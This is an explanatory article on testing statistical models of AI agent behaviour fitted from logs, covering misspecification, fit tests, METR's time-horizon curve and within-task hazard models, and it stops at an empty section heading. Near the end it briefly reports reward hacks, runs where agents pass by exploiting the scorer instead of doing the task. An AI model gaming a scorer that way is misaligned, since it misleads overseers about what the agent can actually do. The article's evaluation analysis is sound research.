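# Validating behavioural models of AI agents fitted from logged data

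## Models, logs and what a fit test shows

An AI agent is an AI model together with its harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and the loop in which the model acts. An agent works in steps, such as reading files, calling programs or changing entries in a database. Companies and researchers who run agents in large numbers keep logs of these steps and often summarise them with a behavioural model, a formula with few parameters that gives the probability of an action or result in a given situation. A behavioural model may be a curve relating success to task length, a table of probabilities for moving from one kind of step to the next, a utility function that accounts for the agent's choices, or a single failure rate.

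The least demanding use of such a model is description, where one curve summarises thousands of records that nobody has time to read. Developers also want to predict how the agent will do on new tasks. Oversight is harder still, because an operator who relies on a model to decide when to halt an agent or call in a human cares most about situations that the agent seldom enters. A model can match the records very well overall and still be badly wrong in those situations, mostly for reasons that statisticians worked out decades before there were AI agents to study.

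### What a log contains

A log is the stored record of what agents did. It consists of runs, also called trajectories, each covering the steps and outcome of one agent's attempt at one task. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and sorted log contents into execution context (which agent, in what state, in which workflow), the inputs and results of each operation, runtime figures such as timestamps and token counts, the reasoning the agent exposed, and the permissions under which it acted. Most logging systems keep the inputs, results and runtime figures, since software can copy them from calls it already observes. Fewer keep reasoning or permissions, and coverage of exchanges between agents is patchy.

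These gaps limit any model fitted to the log. If the log doesn't record whether the agent had write access, the model can't separate runs with access from runs without it, and a real difference in behaviour between them appears as noise.

The outcome also depends on the chosen definition of success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces *Thinkingbox*, a benchmark of 507 business tasks that counts a run as a success only if the agent produces exactly the required side effects. API errors and other system errors count as failures, so a failure rate estimated from that log depends on the infrastructure as well as the agent.

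Thinkingbox has 20 runs of every task, so an evaluator can also estimate pass^k from it, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes simulated customer service, introduced this measure. (The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds.) For a task with success probability ρ and independent runs, pass^k is ρ^k. If c of n runs succeeded, the unbiased estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. Three successes in four runs give a pass^2 of 3/6, or 0.50. Squaring the raw rate of 0.75 gives 0.56, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average. The overall figure in *τ-bench* is the mean of the estimates for each task.

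An agent's average success rate does not determine its pass^k. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give an example with two tasks. The agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on the first, which comes up 75% of the time, and with probability 0.8 on the second, which comes up 25% of the time. Its average success rate is 0.35. A model that used only this average would put pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row on the same task, at 0.35^8, or about 0.02%. The correct figure is about 4.2%, nearly all of it from the easier task. The two figures differ because of heterogeneity, meaning differences between tasks or situations that the model treats as alike. Many evaluations could not reveal heterogeneity because they report a success rate based on a single run, a practice that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises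 as too common.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

The standard way to set a model's parameters is maximum likelihood. For any value θ of the parameters, the model assigns a probability f(y | x; θ) to outcome y in situation x. The analyst takes the probability of what actually happened in each run, multiplies these together (assuming the runs are independent), and picks the θ that makes the product largest. In practice one adds up logarithms instead. With a single success rate p and s successes in n runs, the sum is

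s·log p + (n − s)·log(1 − p),

and setting its derivative to zero gives p = s/n. An agent with 900 successes in 1,000 runs gets an estimate of 90%.

But suppose these runs come from two regimes. A regime is any definable part of the situations an agent meets, such as very short tasks or states close to a violation. The agent succeeds in 92% of the 950 ordinary runs and 52% of the other 50, which belong to a rare regime, perhaps tasks in which a tool breaks halfway. A model with a single success rate can't reproduce both results, so it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that made the data.

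What does maximum likelihood estimate when there is no true value to find? Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a lecture handout, has the short derivation. Write g for the true distribution. As the data grow, the average log-likelihood approaches

E[log f(X; θ)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f_θ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under the truth of the log of the ratio between true and modelled probability. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The first term on the right does not involve θ, so maximising the likelihood comes to the same thing as minimising D. The estimate settles on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth in this sense, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value. The conditions under which this holds go back to Halbert White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. Cosma Shalizi,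 reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes the idea as a weaker demand: convergence to the best approximation to the truth instead of to the truth.

The "closest" model is the one with the smallest average discrepancy from the truth, where each situation is weighted by how often it occurs in the data. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) sets this out for regression models in general. In the example, lowering the estimate from 90% to 72% would improve the fit in the rare regime by 0.38 nats per run (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms) and worsen it in the ordinary regime by 0.12. The estimate stays at 90% because the change would gain about 19 nats over the 50 rare runs and lose about 117 over the 950 ordinary ones.

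If the log had held equal numbers of both kinds, the same method would have given 72% for the same agent. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows the same effect with straight lines. When a line is fitted to a curved relationship, its slope depends on where along the curve the data lie. Their later paper defines a quantity estimated by regression as well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of situations. A parameter from a misspecified model therefore describes the agent and the task mix jointly, and may not hold in a deployment with a different mix.

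A wrong model can still give correct values for some quantities. At this mix, for example, 90% is the correct overall success rate. *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984) proves a necessary and sufficient condition under which maximising a wrong likelihood still yields consistent estimates of the parameters of a mean. This result allows the other assumptions to be wrong but requires the right formula for the mean, so it doesn't help here, where the formula for the mean in each regime is wrong.

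### Three different faults

Misspecification, sampling error and lack of identification call for different remedies, though people often group them together.

Sampling error arises because the log is finite. For an average success rate over M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu write the variance as

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks. Taking their two kinds of task and drawing 100 tasks at random, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points with one run per task and 2.7 with twenty. No number of further runs gets it below 2.6, because what remains is uncertainty about tasks outside the sample. Only more tasks reduce that. And as Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix.

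More data does not reduce misspecification. With a million runs at the same mix, the estimate would be within a tenth of a point of 90% but still 38 points too high in the rare regime. The usual error bars don't reflect this error, because their formula typically assumes that the model is right. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. They compared the textbook standard errors with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid for large samples when the model is wrong. The ratios between the two ranged from about 0.6 to 1.8, depending on the variable. The share of industrial property looked like a strong predictor under the textbook formula, with a t-value of 2.8, but its t-value was only 1.5 under the sandwich formula.

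A parameter is not identified if even unlimited data of a given kind would fail to single out one value for it. One example involves an agent's hazard, which is the rate at which it fails at a given point of a task, given that it has not failed before. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, constructs a curve of success against task length that is fitted perfectly by a hazard that falls during a task, one that stays constant and one that rises. No test of fit to that curve can therefore distinguish the three, but repeated runs of the same task can, under certain assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the broader point that observations of an AI system in one domain may not determine its behaviour outside that domain, because several internal models of the world would have produced the same observations.

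A model can have either of these last two faults without the other. The 90% rate in the example is well identified but wrong. In Zhao's construction, one of the three hazards may be exactly right, but it is impossible to tell which from the curve.

### What the usual tests average over

An aggregate fit test compares model and data pooled over all regimes. Five are in common use, and they differ in what they average.

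Overall calibration compares the average predicted probability with the observed rate. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), which discusses the same problem in models of patient risk, treats this as the lowest of four levels. It is irrelevant on the data used for fitting, since the average prediction will match the observed rate anyway. The second level asks whether predictions are, on average, too extreme or too close to the overall rate. The third, moderate calibration, asks whether about 10% of all cases given a 10% risk have the event. The one-rate model of the agent passes this third level because it predicts a 90% success rate for every run, and 90% of runs succeed. It fails only the fourth level, which requires agreement for every combination of the predictors and which the paper calls utopian. Checking agreement in a short list of regimes that matter is far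 less demanding and is enough to expose the model's error.

Log loss is the average, over runs, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Maximum likelihood minimises the same quantity, so in both, a regime with 5% of the runs has 5% of the weight. Log loss also has no natural pass mark, because even a perfect model can have a loss of 0.325 nats if the agent succeeds 90% of the time everywhere.

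R-squared is the share of the variance in outcomes that the model accounts for. It is low on individual successes and failures even when the model is correct. In the example, a model with the exact success rate in both regimes would have an R-squared of only 0.08. Analysts often compute R-squared on bin averages instead, which gives a much higher value but removes any variation within bins before the test.

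The likelihood-ratio test compares two models, one a special case of the other, by doubling the difference between their total log-likelihoods. If the simpler model is right, the result should be small, below 3.84 in 95% of cases when the models differ by one parameter. The test is sensitive, but only to the alternative the analyst thought of. Splitting the 1,000 runs by day of the week would not detect broken tools unless tools broke more on some days than on others.

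The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the usual choice for quantities such as the number of steps before a failure. It measures the largest gap between the data's cumulative distribution and the model's. It uses a maximum where the other tests use a mean, but it still pools runs from all regimes. If the model is right everywhere else, a regime with 4% of the runs can produce a gap of at most 0.04, however wrong the model is there. That is below the conventional threshold, which is about 0.043 for 1,000 runs. The threshold also assumes that the analyst fixed the parameters beforehand. Fitting them to the same data makes the gaps smaller and the test more lenient still.

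A common safeguard is to keep some data out of fitting and use it only for testing. This protects against overfitting, where a model has fitted the noise in one sample. It offers little protection against a neglected regime if the analyst holds back runs at random, because the held-out runs then have the same mix of regimes as the rest. The one-rate model will again predict about 90%, and the observed rate will again be about 90%. Testing the model in another setting is stricter. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients at 18 centres. When it was tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme.

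### The thousand runs by regime

The table compares the model that uses a 90% success rate everywhere with one that uses a separate rate for each regime. The fourth column gives the difference between actual and predicted successes in standard deviations (z), calculated with the success rate fixed at 90%.

| | Successes | Predicted at 90% | z | Log loss, one rate | Log loss, two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
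| 950 ordinary runs | 874 | 855 | +2.1 | 0.281 | 0.279 |
| 50 rare runs | 26 | 45 | −9.0 | 1.160 | 0.692 |
| All 1,000 runs | 900 | 900 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.299 |

The ordinary runs have 19 more successes than predicted and the rare runs have 19 fewer, so the total matches the prediction exactly. Giving each regime its own rate improves overall log loss by less than 0.026 nats per run, and many analysts would forgo that improvement to keep the model simpler. But in the rare regime, the agent fails almost five times as often as predicted.

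Over 1,000 runs, that small improvement gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 51, far above the threshold of 3.84, which is very strong evidence against the single rate. But an analyst has to split the runs before making this comparison, and that requires either a suspicion about which runs to separate or a method that searches for regimes not specified in advance.

Even a correct split may not expose a wrong model if the log holds too few runs from the rare regime. Suppose it had held only five, three of them successes. The model predicts a 90% success rate, or 4.5 successes. At that rate, three or fewer successes would occur with probability 0.08, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold, so the analyst would keep the model. She would reject it only if she saw two or fewer successes, which an agent with a true rate of 52% produces only 46% of the time. A model that is 38 points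 too high would therefore pass more often than it fails. *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, a page of Shalizi's notes, describes a measure of model adequacy by Bruce Lindsay and Jiawei Liu that is based on this link between sample size and detection. The measure is roughly the number of samples needed to detect, with a chosen reliability, that the model is false. For an error confined to one regime, almost all the samples that help detect it come from that regime.

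## METR's success curve and the tasks it fits badly

METR, a research non-profit, produces the best-known behavioural model of AI agents, a curve that relates an agent's probability of success to the length of the task. The curve gives the agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR plots the 50% horizons against the agents' release dates, and the chart is often cited in arguments about how fast AI is advancing. Because METR also publishes the data, outsiders as well as its own staff have been able to examine the model closely.

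### Two parameters per agent

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the model. If a task takes a skilled human time t, the agent's probability of success is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since σ(0) is one half, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. With a slope of 1, the odds are 2 to 1 for a task half as long as the horizon and 1 to 2 for a task twice as long.

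An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β), which depends heavily on the slope β. If h is 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours and a slope of 0.8 gives 2.1 hours. At 99%, the same slopes give 20 seconds and 2.3 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that they would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method.

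The first task suite had 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The other 66 were single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. The current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as t. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Each agent typically attempts a task six to eight times, and a program scores each run as a pass or fail.

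Since tasks in a family resemble each other, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, which makes a family of 16 tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. It then fits h and β for each agent separately by maximising the sum over tasks of

w(S·log p + (1 − S)·log(1 − p)),

where w is the weight and S the agent's observed success rate on the task. For the confidence intervals METR uses a bootstrap: it draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, refits the curve, and repeats the whole procedure many times.

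In the original paper, the 50% horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, and doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, which implies slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1.

Kwa and colleagues called the logistic fit fairly good but noted a jump in success between tasks of under a minute and longer ones. A smooth curve can't reproduce that jump, and the shortest tasks also differ from the rest in taking only one step. The paper also reports an R-squared of about 0.8 between log human time and success rates averaged over all agents. Averaging raises this figure.

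### How failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

METR examined its success-curve model in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), after finding a mistake in its code. The code had maximised the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to β². Analysts often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but METR had no good reason to pull slopes towards zero. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

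The note also describes a deeper problem that the correction did not address. A logistic curve has a thin tail, so it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. But agents occasionally fail such tasks, as METR shows with a plot for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Suppose an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds in only 90% of runs on 30-second tasks. With a slope of 1, the curve predicts 99.93%, and this error lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.40 nats per run. With a slope of 0.6, it predicts 98.7%, and the reduction is 0.12 nats. An error of about the same size in the middle of the curve, such as predicting 60% when the agent succeeds half the time, lowers it by only 0.02 nats. Maximum-likelihood fitting therefore sacrifices a good deal of accuracy on medium and long tasks to avoid overconfidence on the easiest ones.

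METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, by changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and leaving the other data unchanged. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

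So an agent can get a longer 50% horizon by failing more often on trivial tasks. Estimates from any misspecified model depend on the task mix, and here tasks that take seconds affect an estimate in hours. The effect was substantial only for Opus 4.6, which METR attributes to the model's position near the edge of the suite. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the right-hand end of the curve, so the short tasks have more influence on the fit.

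METR tried several replacements. One multiplies every predicted probability by 0.995, so that even the easiest task carries some chance of failure. Another uses the Cauchy distribution, which has much thicker tails. A third uses a Weibull survival curve, which treats failure as an event that can happen at any point in the task. METR also minimised squared errors instead of using the log-likelihood, which makes probabilities near zero or one much less influential, and it tried local averages and splines that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

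METR compared these curves on unseen data by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each agent's curve to the other families and predicting the agent's success on the one left out. This is a stricter test than holding back random runs, because near-copies of the test tasks can't leak into the fitting data. A logistic curve with the same slope for all agents did best on both squared error and log loss. Estimating a separate slope for each agent apparently adds more noise than information. If a common slope is right, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so a separate chart of 80% horizons would rank the agents in the same order.

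The original logistic curve, the version with a ceiling, the Weibull curve and one of the local methods all had similar errors on the held-out task families. Held-out error averaged over all task lengths therefore did little to distinguish these curves, even though they give quite different horizons. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports a similar result from applying METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. A curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take ranked AI models in nearly the same order as the logistic curve and gave horizons of comparable size. The paper therefore treats the logistic curve as a convenient form and does not claim that it describes how a model's reasoning degrades.

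### Task choice and errors in human times

Most of METR's tasks are private, but developers could in principle have trained on the public ones. Dropping the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in the current suite are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 generally does well on optimisation problems of this kind. Even if the scores are legitimate, a handful of tasks rated at eight hours accounts for about 40% of the horizon. These tasks also show how success can rise with length, if the eight-hour tasks happen to suit an agent and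 the shorter ones don't, but a logistic curve with a positive slope parameter can only fall as tasks get longer.

The human times are uncertain too. METR compared people who had attempted the same task and estimated that 80% of individual times lie within a factor of about three of the true length. The factor is four for the expert estimates. Errors this large weaken the apparent link between length and success, because some tasks the agent completes look longer than they are and some it fails look shorter. This makes the fitted curve too flat, which again lowers the 80% horizon and, for agents near the edge of the suite, raises the 50% horizon. The longest recorded times are also likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are.

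As a simple check, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours. That lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

METR also used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added extra noise to the human times, in an amount λ measured relative to the noise already there, and refitted the curve to 200 such datasets at each level of λ. It then modelled the ratio of the new horizon to the original as exp(κλ), estimated κ, and set λ to −1 to estimate what the horizon would be with no noise.

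The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected figures in the second column follow from the percentage changes that METR gives.

| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50%, corrected for noise | 50%, corrected, private tasks only | 80%, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | about 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 25 min |
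| Logistic, common slope | about 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull survival | about 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min | 1 h 14 min |

The four curves nearly agree after the correction. The common-slope curve hardly changes, probably because all the agents share one slope, which a single agent's noisy data can't flatten. This stability is some reason to prefer the common-slope curve.

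The correction is shaky because it extends a trend beyond the data. When METR added about as much noise as the times already contain, the horizon of Opus 4.6 sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled. METR says that correcting for noise might reduce frontier 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from November, takes account of failed human attempts, whereas METR uses only the times of people who succeeded. Including the failures raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because they imply that the tasks are harder for people than the successful times suggest. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation widens the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every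 variant. The reanalysis did not test for bias from METR's stronger human testers tending to get the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

The horizon also depends on whose time is used to measure task length. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers did. The agents' success matched the contractors' times much better. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore succeeds on about half its attempts at tasks that take a capable newcomer a day, and a maintainer might need only an hour or so for the same tasks.

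METR says that reasonable alternatives to its modelling choices generally give results within its confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices. The intervals are wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The private-task figures in the table are less than half the headline number, but they still fall just inside that range.

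The bootstrap shows that the 12-hour estimate is imprecise, but it is weaker as a defence of the curve. It refits the same formula to every draw of tasks, so a curve that is too flat would be too flat each time.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

METR's formula gives every task of a given length the same probability of success, but GPT-5's results varied widely among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

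Nguyen and Fithian measured this across 26 AI models by counting how often a model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent and had the success probabilities that the common-slope curve assigns, this should happen for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share is 83%.

This check is simple to run on any log with repeated attempts. As in Milletarì and Kundu's two-task example, a model that ignores differences between tasks gives the wrong pass^k. If runs were independent with a 50% success rate, all six attempts would succeed on 1.6% of tasks, but GPT-5 succeeded in all six on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. A company relying on the curve would also expect retries to help on tasks where retrying never helps.

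The dependence between runs is less of a problem for the curve itself. Nguyen and Fithian note that wrongly assuming independence does not necessarily make the estimated average success wrong, and Monfort and colleagues' theorem covers this situation. METR's bootstrap also draws whole families and tasks, so its intervals don't treat eight identical results on one task as eight separate pieces of evidence.

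Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so "80% horizon" is ambiguous. It could mean the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it would succeed in 80% of attempts on randomly drawn tasks of that length, which statisticians call the marginal success rate. If difficulty varies symmetrically, both definitions give the same 50% horizon, because harder tasks lower the average success rate as much as easier tasks raise it. They give different 80% horizons, because easier tasks can raise an already high success rate only a little, while harder tasks can lower it a lot.

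An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1 on tasks of typical difficulty has an 80% horizon of 3 hours on those tasks. Suppose difficulty varies, and a task one standard deviation harder than typical is as hard as a typical task five times longer. The marginal 80% horizon, based on success averaged over difficulty, is then about 1.7 hours. If the factor is ten instead of five, it is about one hour.

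Someone about to give an agent an unfamiliar task, knowing only roughly how long it would take a person, needs the marginal figure, which averages over differences in difficulty among tasks of that length. METR's method comes close to this figure without adjustment because it pools all runs on tasks of similar length, so differences in difficulty flatten the curve. An item-response model estimates each task's difficulty separately, so it gives the typical figure unless the analyst then averages over the variation in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian do.

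Some of the flatness in a success curve comes from errors in human times, which an analyst would like to remove, but some comes from real differences between tasks, which anyone predicting success on a new task should keep. The fitted slope combines the two, and an analyst can't separate them using a log with only one recorded length per task.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the agent. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this. In their first model the log of the odds is

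α − β·f(log t),

where α is the ability of the AI model, and f is a flexible curve, a spline, that can bend but never fall. All 26 AI models share the same f and the same β. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, and Nguyen and Fithian think this was because it fitted a separate one to each agent. One agent's results are too sparse to locate a bend.

Their second model adds item-response theory, which testing specialists use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each task has its own hidden difficulty, and f(log t) is the average difficulty for tasks of its length. Tasks in the same family share part of their deviation from that average, and runs by one AI model on one task may be correlated.

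In both models, f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that flat part, the time a task takes a person is a weak predictor of whether an agent will succeed. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

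Nguyen and Fithian tested this by dividing the 79 families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Besides squared error and log loss, they used a score that measures the accuracy of the horizon directly. For an 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2, so the score is best when the horizon is in the right place, whatever the shape of the rest of the curve. They combined each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both new models had better average scores than the common-slope logistic in all 12 combinations.

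Much of the gain came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the difference was too uncertain to show which curve fit better. Some of the new 50% horizons in the GPT-4 group fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, so METR's reassurance about alternative curves, which it illustrated mainly with Opus 4.6, does not hold for all older models. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. A straight line had seemed to describe the whole suite well because its error was confined to one range of task lengths and mostly affected agents with horizons in that range.

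It is unclear how far this flat stretch holds outside METR's suite. The suite has only 228 tasks, so the flat stretch may reflect the particular tasks METR included at those lengths.

Nguyen and Fithian also took the abilities α from their second model, which are not in units of time, and rescaled them to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R-squared of 0.996, and visibly better than the second model's own time horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where they are a poor estimate of the length of task that an agent completes half the time. That may be enough for comparing agents, but an operator deciding whether to trust an agent with a 20-minute task needs the success rate at 20 minutes.

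### Beyond the longest tasks

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing suite. This is because, under the formula, small changes in the success rate on the longest tasks produce large changes in the horizon. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If it succeeds on 80% of them, the horizon is 81 hours, and at 90% it is 311 hours.

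The rule for scoring a run matters as much as the choice of curve. METR's reviewers look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent passes by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task, and may re-score them. An analyst could count such a run as a failure, leave it out, or accept the score it received. In June 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated reward hacks. The last figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. A better curve would not settle which estimate is right, because each uses a different definition of success.

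METR has since extended the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update of 20 November, has an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. Some of the new tasks should take people far longer than the old ones and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Also reporting second-hand, Faisal (2026) cites *The Information* in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

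The agents did much worse where the work called for judgment. In one task they had to design new evaluations for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The time a task takes humans is a poor guide to success in some other areas too. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's earlier work on video understanding, where the two had a low correlation.

Longer tasks add some of the data that the right-hand end of the curve lacked, but they don't guarantee that the curve keeps its shape. Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the present range, and that checks assuming a straight line would not detect the change.

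## Whether agents fail at a constant rate within a task

METR's success curve compares different tasks. Its shape would give the agent's hazard, or rate of failure, at each point of a task if the curve also described one long run that continues until the agent fails. A hazard that rises during a task gives an operator a reason to split long tasks between fresh agents, while a falling hazard makes supervision most useful near the start of a run.

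Between May 2025 and November 2026, analysts of METR's data first favoured a constant hazard, then a falling one, and then came to doubt whether the curve can be used to tell if the hazard is constant.

### Half-lives

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The minutes are those a human would need, as in METR's curve. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

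S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

so the 50% horizon h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of 10 minutes.

This pattern would arise if a task were a long chain of subtasks and the agent had to get every one right. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks work this way and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

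He drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He considered the exponential more plausible in advance because it has one parameter, while METR's curve has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which he considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise. He ran no formal test of fit and called the results suggestive.

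METR's human testers did not follow the constant-rate pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, and a half-life of 1.5 hours implies 6% success at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12. Their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord's essay mistakenly gives the two predictions as 12.5% and 6.25%, which understates the gap. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, but Ord also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard. In a footnote he added that the same could happen with agents if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

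### Weibull fits with a falling hazard

The usual next step in survival analysis is the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. At κ = 1 the curve is Ord's exponential.

Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data in January 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that the fitted shapes clustered around 0.6 for AI models and that the shape for humans was about 0.37. Every AI model had a shape significantly below 1, which persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant hazard and conclude that agents' hazards systematically decline as a task goes on. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull and so can never fit better.

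The change affects predictions far from the 50% horizon. With κ = 0.6, the agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours succeeds on 35% of 24-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. Its 80% horizon is 1.8 hours instead of 3.9, and its 99% horizon is 37 seconds instead of 10 minutes.

METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Ord leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he was more confident that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. He expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like κ because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon was only ordinary. He was puzzled that its estimated κ was close to those of other AI models, and suspected noise.

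### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

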